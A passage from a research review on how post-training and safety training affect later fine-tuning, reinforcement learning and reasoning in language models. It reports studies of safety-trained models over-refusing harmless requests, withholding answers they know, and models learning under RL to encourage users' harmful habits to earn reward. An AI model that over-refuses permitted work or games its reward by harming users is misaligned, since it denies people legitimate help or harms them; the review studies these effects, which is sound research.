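Many of the losses in these experiments came from training models to imitate answers. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, SFT harmed the aligned OLMo model, while RL helped models on the same kinds of task. In the programming study, SFT harmed the aligned Llama model, while DPO helped models on the same kinds of task. When Ettinger and colleagues developed Olmo 3, imitating a stronger model's answers lowered the average score, but using the same answers for preference optimisation raised it. Wu and colleagues also tried DPO on 1,000 pairs of mathematics answers, and the aligned Llama-3.1-8B's average changed by no more than 0.2 points. If values had made these models unable to learn, the choice of training method should matter less.

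Imitation is most likely to harm a model when the new examples are worse than those it has already learned from. Developers put great effort into their post-training data, so a few thousand examples from a public collection may add nothing. Even mediocre examples can help a base model, because it has not been trained to answer questions. This would also explain why direct training helped some aligned models in the *Shadow-FT* experiments, such as Falcon3-10B, if their developers had trained them less thoroughly or on different material.

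New examples can also clash with a model's style. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes a method in which a stronger model helps the model being trained write its own training examples, so that they keep its style. Training on these examples made the post-trained Qwen3-8B better at writing code. Its base model also improved, but finished 17.7% behind the post-trained model after this training and 11% behind the post-trained model before it. These examples also worked better for the base model than examples written by the stronger model alone, so new data can conflict with a base model's style too.

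A model that starts with a high score has less room to improve. The aligned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began with a code-quality rating of 7.59 out of 10 and ended at 7.58, and Sivapiran and Uddin suggest that it had already reached its limit. That limit may be well below a perfect score if the training data contains nothing new to the model. A limit can explain why a model's score doesn't rise, but not why it would fall.

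Other developers have found little reason to prefer base models as a starting point. *Intern-S1* (2025), a technical report on a model for scientific work, compared base and aligned models as starting points in experiments with small models. The two gave similar results in one comparison, and the aligned model did better in another, where its post-training had probably improved its coding. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) found that aligned models had only a modest final advantage in RL for personalised answers.

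Even if aligned models did learn less in general, it wouldn't be clear that their values were the cause. Safety data made up only a small share of Olmo 3's post-training. The rest taught the model to solve problems, follow instructions, write code and hold conversations. The aligned model also received more training than the base model, and no comparison model was given the same amount of neutral training to show the effect of the extra training alone. Most of the other models' developers haven't published a comparable breakdown, and some programming models may have had very little safety training.

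### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task temporarily from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot or in-context learning. Post-training could weaken this ability even if the model can still learn from further training, so in-context learning needs a separate test.

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tested it by weakening post-training by degrees. They used a method called partial adaptation, which blends the parameters of the two versions:

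blended model = base model + λ × (aligned model − base model)

A blend with λ = 0 is the base model, and one with λ = 1 is the aligned model. The experiment used nine values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth, for each of 18 pairs of models. Each blend was tested with worked examples in the prompt on 21 language tasks, including classifying text, finding names and answering questions about a passage.

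For all 18 pairs, the best few-shot score came from a λ below 1, and for 17 of them the best blend scored higher than both original models. Llama-3 8B improved the most, with scores of 59.4 for the base model, 58.3 for the aligned model and 61.9 for the half-and-half blend. However, the blend was worse as an assistant, and its win rate against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval was 15.8 percentage points lower. The best blend for the newer Llama-3.3 70B raised its few-shot score from 70.0 to 71.4 and lowered its AlpacaEval win rate by less than 1 point.

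This suggests that full-strength post-training slightly harms few-shot learning, but the evidence is mixed. The unblended aligned models scored higher than their base models in half of the 18 pairs. İrsoy and colleagues also chose the best of nine blends using the same tasks they used to report its score, which slightly favours the blends. Averaging the parameters of related models may also help for other reasons, and they note that Meta averaged checkpoints when it made Llama 3.3.

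The researchers also suggest an explanation that has little to do with learning. Post-training encourages long, conversational answers, while many of these tasks require a single word or an exact quotation. A model may understand the examples but wrap its answer in text that the scoring program can't read. This can't explain every result, because for some multiple-choice tasks the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of having the model write an answer.

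*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which aligned models benefit more from examples than base models do. The researchers gave each model 20 attempts at every problem in GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Without examples in the prompt, the aligned Llama3-70B solved about 58% of the problems and its base model solved 91%. With eight examples, the aligned model solved 91.5% and the base model 95.4%. The aligned model evidently could do the mathematics, and the examples helped it use that ability.

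The base models used a method that starts each attempt with a different likely first token, while the aligned models sampled repeatedly at random, which may produce less varied answers. The choice of grading program also made a large difference. On another mathematics test, the aligned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one program and only 0.8 points below with a second. Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which part of post-training causes the differences.

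### Knowledge that a model withholds

If a model scores lower after post-training, it may have lost knowledge or it may be declining to share it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, previously titled *The Alignment Veto*. They gave 26 models a set of 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They expected safety training to cause refusals on 29 sensitive questions, on topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance.

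They score each answer by its distance from the average answer people gave in that country:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 4, if the survey average is 2.5 and the model answers 3.1, the accuracy is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model shows how refusals developed. These are its results on the sensitive questions after each stage of post-training.

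| After | Questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| RL | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The refusal rate nearly quadrupled, but accuracy on the answered questions did not fall. If post-training had erased what the model knew about these societies, its remaining answers would probably have been less accurate. But the model answered fewer questions at each stage, and it may have stopped answering those it knew least about. That would keep average accuracy up even if the model had lost some knowledge.

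For refused questions, Zahraei and colleagues examined the model's token probabilities at the point where it began to refuse. They used only the probabilities of the possible answers, such as the numbers 1 to 4, to calculate an average implied answer. Across the models, these implied answers had an accuracy of 0.718 on sensitive questions, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely.

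Part of this advantage may come from the calculation, because an average over several possible answers tends to fall near the middle of the scale, where it can't be very far from the survey average. But the whole distribution of probabilities was also closer to the distribution of people's answers, and moderately sensitive questions showed no advantage. Zahraei and colleagues warn that the measure is only meaningful across many questions, because relabeling the answer options can change a single result.

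They also strengthened or weakened the internal direction associated with refusal while models were generating text, which moved the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. At the lowest setting, the model gave the answer its internal probabilities had favoured. In another test, they copied internal activity from a prompt the model had answered about one country into a prompt it had refused about another. In 42 of 48 cases, this changed whether the model answered, although the cases covered only 8 questions in one model.

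This is strong evidence that at least some of the missing answers were withheld rather than lost. However, it concerns attitudes in surveys, not facts or skills, and Zahraei and colleagues didn't train the models any further. If further training weakened refusals, accuracy over all the questions could rise even if the models learned nothing new.

Refusals probably explain little of the loss in the fine-tuning experiments. Chang and colleagues found that models only occasionally refused to write procedures, and that most of these refusals came from the most advanced commercial models. Mathematics and programming tests rarely contain anything a model would refuse. The aligned OLMo-3-7B also scored 8 points lower after it was trained to write procedures, and nothing suggests that this training made it refuse more often.

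### Adding only safety data

To separate values from the rest of post-training, researchers would have to vary only the safety data and then teach each version the same skill. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) comes close. It compares models that received different amounts of safety data, including none, and measures how useful and how harmful they are before and after fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless tasks. Its main findings are that more safety data tended to make the models safer, and that safety data similar to the later task gave less lasting protection than dissimilar data. Models with no safety data are an imperfect control for learning because they may also have received less training overall.

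*LoX* (2025) used a similar sequence, training models on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety examples and then on mathematics problems from GSM8K. After the mathematics training, the model with the fewest safety examples complied with 33% of harmful requests, while the one with the most complied with 15%. This shows that the effects of safety training last better when it uses more examples, but not whether the extra examples make mathematics harder to learn.

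*GR-SAP* found a small loss of accuracy on new tasks, which came from mixing safety data into the later training at a ratio of 0.1. This loss reflects competition between two kinds of data in the same training stage, and all the models compared had already gone through safety training.

The Allen Institute's published data would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could repeat Olmo 3's post-training with harmless examples of similar length and quality in place of the safety examples, then train both this version and the original to write procedures, as Chang and colleagues did. If the version without safety examples also lost about 8 points, values could not be the main cause of that loss.

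## Reinforcement learning started from aligned and unaligned checkpoints

RL depends more on what a model already does than SFT does, because RL can reward only answers that the model itself produces. Earlier training that makes good answers rare can therefore slow RL, even if it would not slow SFT. Safety training might have this effect, as might any post-training that makes a model's answers less varied.

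### Why rare attempts matter

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a group of k attempts contains at least one success with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For k = 16 and p = 1%, this probability is about 15%. If earlier training lowers p to 0.1%, it falls to 1.6%. The developer could get back to 15% by sampling about 160 attempts per group, so a tenfold drop in p means each useful group takes about ten times as many attempts. Learning stops only if p is so low that the developer can't sample enough attempts to get a success.

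Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same problem. In a simple version, each answer receives a score called its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of 16 answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.0625, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.94 and each wrong one about −0.06. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The model therefore learns as little from a problem it solves 99% of the time as from one it solves 1% of the time.

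DAPO, a variant of GRPO, draws extra answers and discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong (*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Ettinger and colleagues did much the same for Olmo 3. This keeps groups with no training signal out of the batch, but it can't create a signal for a problem the model never solves.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that seems to have got stuck in this way. Its score on a mathematics test dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and only 1% of them still contained a final answer in the required form. Because almost every attempt failed, most updates gave the model no differences in reward to learn from.

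Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point:

penalty = β × average of ln(current probability / starting probability)

The average is over the answers the model now gives, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model can take one of two approaches, and RL raises the useful one to 50% of attempts. If the starting model used that approach 10% of the time, the average is 0.51. If it used the approach only 0.1% of the time, the average is 2.76. A strong penalty therefore helps to preserve earlier habits, including refusals, because the penalty is larger for adopting behavior that was rare in the starting model.

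Developers often keep this penalty weak or leave it out. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) sets β to 0.01, which would reduce the larger penalty to about 0.03. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty to let the model change more freely, and report that this did not make training unstable.

### How much variety post-training removes

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that RL from human feedback made answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. The same year, O'Mahony and colleagues linked a similar loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward stage.

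Entropy is a common measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts it into a branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely choices at each token. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when the researchers supplied a short opening in an aligned model's style. The base model could evidently already answer in this narrow way, and post-training made it the default.

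The aligned model's whole answers are also less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B each answer 200 questions 10 times, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the aligned model's into 3.58.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of output diversity through the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero version was trained with RL straight from the base model. Changes are given in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

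| Version | SFT | Preference optimisation | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the large drop in Think's variety to SFT data that came from only two other models. Instruct started as a copy of Think made after SFT, was then trained on data from more sources, and regained much of the lost variety. Later training on broader data can therefore partly reverse narrowing.

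Safety data is unlikely to explain most of this, because it was such a small share of the SFT examples. It made up more of the preference data for Instruct (about 10%) than for Think, by Ettinger and colleagues' counts, and Instruct did lose more variety at that stage. But the two preference datasets also differed in many other ways, and Think had little variety left to lose.

Some of the lost answers were wrong, so less variety doesn't always mean fewer useful attempts. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone on MBPP, the collection of programming problems, only 38% of the loss in variety remained. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and Think in 93%, but with 16 attempts per problem, every version solved at least 94% of them. These measurements leave out the reasoning before the final answer, where variety may matter more for RL.

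Entropy also predicts RL results poorly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still reached 71.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 77.2% for the best method. *Intern-S1* reports that a base model had slightly higher entropy than its aligned counterpart, and that adjusting the RL settings could usually offset gaps of that size.

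### The same RL from different checkpoints

Researchers call RL on a base model without any SFT "zero RL". *RLVER* (2025) traces the recent wave of such work to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers also used zero RL to train a version called R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to a trillion-parameter model.

Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning (RL) to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, using 13,300 mathematics problems. The model's scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, so RL did more than make its usual answers more consistent. The base model had already seen instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, which probably helped.

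*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL on the same questions, starting from checkpoints taken during pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind and reports that RL can substantially improve reasoning even fairly early in pretraining. It also reports that RL after SFT mainly makes correct answers more consistent, while RL without SFT can also increase the number of problems a model solves given many attempts. This is some evidence that SFT narrows what later RL can find.

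Starting RL from a narrower model can still lead to a better final model. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on science and general reasoning problems. The base model averaged 27.9 on four tests. RL alone raised this to 37.6, SFT alone to 41.8, and SFT followed by RL to 42.9. When they used the easier problems for SFT and the harder ones for RL, the average reached 43.8.

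At the start of RL, the base model's entropy was about 2.0 and the SFT model's was about 0.30, equivalent to roughly 7.4 and 1.35 equally likely choices per token. The base model's entropy fell steeply in the first 20 steps and eventually dropped below the SFT model's. The SFT answers came from an aligned model, so they probably also taught the base model facts and methods that would have been hard for it to discover by trial and error.

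Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RL from two later checkpoints of Olmo 3, one after SFT and the other after preference optimisation. This table gives the average over ten tests and five of the individual results. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last column is calculated from their scores, and a negative number means the preference-trained model gained less.

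| Test | After SFT: before and after RL | After preference optimisation: before and after RL | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1, 71.9 | 72.7, 74.1 | −0.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6, 62.4 | 62.7, 64.2 | −3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6, 70.0 | 74.6, 73.2 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8, 70.7 | 75.1, 73.4 | −4.6 |
| GPQA | 45.8, 42.7 | 48.6, 50.2 | +4.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9, 82.8 | 75.9, 82.3 | +1.5 |

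The two models gained almost the same amount on average, and the preference-trained model stayed ahead. It gained less in competition mathematics and programming, where it had started well ahead, but more on GPQA. These are single runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The preference-trained model also had lower entropy at the start, but it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. In terms of the sampling formula, preference optimisation had made the answers more similar without making correct ones rarer.

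### Why an aligned start is often faster

In most comparisons, the aligned version of a model does better than the base version early in RL, but there is little difference by the end. In *Search-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search engine. The aligned versions started with a higher reward and improved faster, but the base versions reached a similar final reward. In *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (2025), a base model learning to work out what a user wants also improved more slowly but reached a comparable final score.

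*Logic-RL* (2025) found that the aligned and unaligned versions improved at almost the same rate. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), an aligned Qwen2.5-7B did better at chess than its base model. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, aligned models adjusted the length of their answers sooner than unaligned models and finished about 2% ahead of them.

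The aligned models in *Search-R1* gained less overall because they started higher, but they improved faster, which is evidence against a general resistance to new training.

Much of the early advantage seems to come from following the required format. A program that checks answers may reject a correct answer it can't find, so a model that doesn't know the format earns few rewards. *ACLArena* (2026) found that when a model was trained with RL on search tasks without SFT, it gave fewer validly formatted answers and more of its answers were cut off. Ettinger and colleagues found that their base model did much better with simple prompts than with the special formatting used for assistants.

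Misra and colleagues showed that a small amount of SFT can make later RL more effective. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. RL without SFT reached 35.0%. SFT on the correct GSM8K solutions reached 43.6%, and RL then raised the score to 60.7%. But SFT on eight three-line addition examples, all with wrong sums, led to 69.3% after RL.

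Those eight examples could hardly have taught the model mathematics, but they showed it how to lay out its working and its answer. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so the exact figure may depend heavily on chance. Most of the other small sets of addition examples also led to better results than the full GSM8K solutions.

The researchers then tried 360 ways of corrupting the GSM8K solutions. When every solution was corrupted, average accuracy after SFT fell to 13.8%, but RL brought it back to about 60%. The worst version scored close to zero before RL, but after RL no version scored more than 1.83 points below the one trained on correct solutions.

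The sampling formula shows how a model could recover from such a low start. An accuracy of about 0.04% with two attempts means that the chance of success on each attempt, p, is about 0.02%, so a group of eight attempts would contain a success about 0.16% of the time. Over 40,000 steps with one group each, about 64 groups would contain a success even if p never rose, and each success makes the next more likely. A trained habit of answering wrongly resembles a trained refusal in that both make correct answers rare. RL overcame the habit here, but only in one small model and on one kind of problem.

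Short RL runs can make a model look less able to learn than it is. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pilot in which 15 steps of GRPO raised an aligned 3-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314. One pass of SFT raised it to 0.785, so the model could learn the task.

### When earlier fine-tuning limits RL

RL doesn't always make up for a poor starting checkpoint. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and compared their mathematics scores before and after RL. Repeating the same SFT examples substantially raised Qwen3-4B's score before RL but lowered its score afterwards. In some cases, a model did worse than it would have without SFT. This agrees with the loss that Liu and colleagues found after 32 passes through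 the same mathematics examples.

The score after SFT was therefore an unreliable guide to the final result. A better one was pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Kang and colleagues estimated it by drawing n = 256 answers to each problem, counting the c correct ones, and calculating:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If only 1 of the 256 answers is correct, pass@64 is 25%, while the chance of success on a single attempt is about 0.4%. Pass@64 can therefore detect rare successes that RL could build on.

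Kang and colleagues ranked their models before RL by pass@64 and by the ordinary score, then compared each ranking with the final results. When they varied the number of SFT examples and passes, the rank correlation for Llama3-8B was 0.95 with pass@64 and 0.75 with the ordinary score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.78. When they varied the selection of SFT data, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98 with pass@64, and 0.69 and 0.70 with the ordinary score.

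Other experiments suggest that how SFT is done matters. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a gentler form of SFT that leaves entropy higher. During RL, its models improved slowly at first but finished ahead of those given standard SFT. In *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), SFT before RL made the RL less effective at teaching models to solve visual puzzles. The models in that experiment didn't need SFT to learn the format, so SFT offered little benefit to offset the loss.

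Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model" and weaken later RL in reasoning, programming and mathematics, though it gives no figures. Meta then dropped more than half of its SFT data, which other models had rated as easy, and 95% for its largest model. This suggests that Meta suspected the cause was too many easy examples rather than values.

### Looking for the effect of values

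No published study appears to have varied only the refusal or value data in post-training and then run identical RL on each version. The studies above vary all of post-training at once, or the amount and quality of SFT in subjects such as mathematics. Comparing pass@64 on mathematics problems between models trained with and without refusal data would be a first check that takes little compute. If the scores were the same, refusals would be unlikely to slow RL in mathematics by keeping the model from producing correct attempts.

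In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) come closest to testing values. They ran the same GRPO training on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Each model acted as a life coach and was rewarded according to another model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, so giving it could earn a high reward.

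Both base models learned to encourage these users, while chat models of the same size did so only a little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training had made harmful answers so rare that RL had little chance to reward them. But the chat models had also been through the rest of post-training, which may have made them better at giving sensible advice.

Even if safety training was the cause, it did not stop the chat models from learning the task. Larger ones earned high rewards while giving much less harmful advice, for example by asking the user questions. But the protection was not reliable. In two other settings, larger chat models learned more harmful behaviour than smaller ones. In the life-coach setting, a 4-billion-parameter chat model's harmful behaviour did not increase during the first half of training, but then rose sharply.

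The researchers could not predict this from 100 answers sampled from each model before RL, perhaps partly because the relevant behaviour was rare. A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. Each training run sampled about 1,500 answers for the users who wanted encouragement, which raises the chance to about 78%.

Values can also narrow a model's reasoning on harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that safety-trained reasoning models can't explore potentially harmful lines of thought in a controlled way, which contributes to refusals of ambiguous but harmless requests. Researchers already use RL to teach safety, as in *Beyond SFT* (2025). The 2026 study used it to reward a 1.5-billion-parameter model both for exploring harmful reasoning and for ending with a safe answer. The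 model learned to do both, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the other models tested without becoming less safe. Safety training had made such reasoning rare, but RL could still teach it once the reward covered the reasoning as well as the final answer.

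## Safety training before and after reasoning training

Developers can give a model safety training before it learns to reason at length, afterwards, or both. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had it both times, so its results show how each stage of training changed the effects of the one before it.

Huang and colleagues used three published reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The developers of all three had trained the same aligned model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues then added another round of safety training, with five passes of SFT over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This imitates the training order of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used RL for helpfulness and harmlessness after reasoning training.

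The experiment compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and differs for each request. A separate model judged the answers to 1,000 harmful test requests. These are the results for s1.1-32B, the main model. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
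|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals took ten minutes on eight GPUs and left the model scoring 8 points lower than it had before it learned to reason. Training on refusals that included reasoning lowered its score much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests.

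Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. Each cell gives the GPQA score and then the share of harmful answers.

| Model | After reasoning training | Then short refusals | Then reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 50.7% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 54.5%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 29.5% | 34.8%, 1.2% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

Training on short refusals lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. After training on reasoned refusals, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had generated the refusals. The same data lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points and did not make it safer.

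### The gain before the loss

In Huang and colleagues' study, the reasoning training stage is better evidence about early values than the later loss they emphasise. The starting model was already aligned, and reasoning training still raised its average score by 22.6 points, so any restriction from its safety training left room for a large gain. Most of the safety training's effect was lost, however, as harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%.

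*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller pair of models. The aligned Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.2% on reasoning tests and gave safe answers 82.8% of the time. The reasoning model s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on the reasoning tests but gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

Neither experiment had a control that left out the early safety data, so the results don't show how large the gain would have been without it. Early safety training would have reduced the gain by about 2.4 points if such a control had gained 25 points, but would not have reduced it if the control had gained 22.

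### Forgetting in both directions

Reasoning data can weaken safety, as other benign fine-tuning does. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this effect using 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 1.5% of them, nearly all for mentioning ricin in a scientific context. Training on such data never rewards a refusal, and it teaches the model to keep working on a question until it has an answer. When Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for "the f word" in Spanish, it wrote more than 700 words considering candidates and then gave a vulgar verb.

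The model can probably still recognise harmful requests. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten safety examples, and its share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is dangerous, so they must have reactivated an ability it already had. *Beyond SFT* found that Qwen3-8B's safety score on requests involving deception was 0.90 when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first. Both modes use the same parameters, so the model could still produce the safer behaviour, but reasoning made it less likely.

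Safety training may also have suppressed some of the lost reasoning ability rather than erased it. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B refused about half of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests. Xie and colleagues also found that its answers to mathematics problems shared few words with its earlier ones, which they attribute to repeated refusal phrases. If the model was refusing mathematics problems, it lost some points because it withheld answers, not because it had forgotten how to solve the problems. Briefly retraining the model on reasoning could help distinguish the two, since a suppressed skill should return quickly, but neither group tried this.

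### Running both orders

No published study appears to have run safety and reasoning training in both orders on matched data. The closest is *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), which does this for safety and helpfulness in agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions. From each starting model, the researchers trained four kinds of version:

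- safety only
- helpfulness only
- safety, then helpfulness
- helpfulness, then safety

They trained each kind at two values of a setting called β, 0.05 and 0.1. To measure how much of the early safety training survived, they calculated its persistence:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The model with both stages gets safety training first, then helpfulness training. Suppose it scores 74 for safety, while the helpfulness-only model scores 50 and the safety-only model scores 80 (invented numbers). Persistence is then (74 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.8. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had completely reversed the effect of safety training.

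Safety training persisted through later helpfulness training. When the order was reversed, the later safety training dominated, and the models ended up much like those trained on safety alone.

The second result resembles what short refusals did to reasoning in the *Safety Tax* experiment. The first seems to conflict with that experiment, where reasoning training undid most of the effect of earlier safety training. One possible explanation is that helpfulness training changed little about how the models worked, while reasoning training made them deliberate at length before each answer, a situation the earlier refusals had not covered.

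Unlike the *Safety Tax* experiment, this design includes a model that can serve as a control, the one trained only for helpfulness. Comparing its gain in helpfulness with that of the model that learned safety first would help show whether early safety training held back later learning, but the comparison has two problems. The model that learned safety first may score lower because it declines risky tasks, even if it learned just as much. It has also had more training than the control. Using mathematics as the later skill would avoid the first problem, and giving the control a neutral first stage would avoid the second.

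### Why the order matters

In ordinary training, each stage changes the parameters that the next one starts from. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as an inequality:

U_B(U_A(π)) ≠ U_A(U_B(π))

π is the model, and U_A and U_B are two training stages. The study did not involve safety, but it found that a stage can make a model more capable and also harder to teach. After RL on problems with checkable answers, models were substantially stronger, but later training with feedback from a teacher model harmed them. In another comparison, two checkpoints with equal accuracy responded very differently to the same RL, which agrees with what Kang and colleagues found.

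If training stages interfere by overwriting each other's parameters, giving each stage its own parameters should make their order unimportant. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) tested this on question answering and summarisation by training a separate set of added parameters for each stage. It compared three versions, two that ran the stages in opposite orders and one that alternated between them, and their final scores were within 0.2 points of one another.

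The same data can also have different effects at different stages of training. *Safety Mid-Training* trained Qwen3-4B on the same self-generated reasoning either in midtraining or later as SFT. Midtraining lowered the share of successful attacks from 22.8% to 7.5% and improved general skills. SFT left the share unchanged and improved general skills only slightly.

### Mixing safety with reasoning

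Training safety and reasoning together avoids having to choose an order. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) observed that safety tends to fade when a model is later trained on complex tasks, so its model was trained on general capability first, then on safety, values and capability together. When *SAVeR²* (2026) removed general reasoning data from RL for safety, general capability dropped noticeably and safety did not improve.

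Olmo 3 is a larger example of a model whose SFT data combines safety with reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers at each training stage. On SORRY-Bench, the rate was 39.0% for the base model. After SFT, it was 8.9% for Think, the reasoning version, and 3.0% for Instruct. Preference optimisation raised the rate in both, and after RL the rates were 7.6% and 3.9%. A model that learns reasoning and safety together can therefore reason and still behave fairly safely. The two versions had different data and objectives, so the gap between them does not show that reasoning itself makes a model less safe.

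### The same refusals at different costs

The size of the safety tax depends heavily on how developers train the model. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) also used DirectRefusal, but with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The studies used different tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Model | Parameters trained | Reasoning, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
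|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | All | 63.4%, 32.5% | 60.4%, 0.8% |
| s1.1-7B | All | 57.8%, 18.5% | 55.1%, 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | LoRA | 67.7%, 62.9% | 52.3%, 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | 76.1%, 78.0% | 35.1%, 24.4% |

With LoRA, the models lost far less reasoning ability but also gained less safety. Training harder than necessary may have caused much of the reasoning loss in the first two rows, especially since ten examples were enough to restore most refusals.

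The effect of adding more safety data also varies between studies. When Xie and colleagues increased the safety data from 100 to 600 examples, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. But *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning stayed stable with anywhere from 100 to 2,000 examples.

### Why unfamiliar text does more damage

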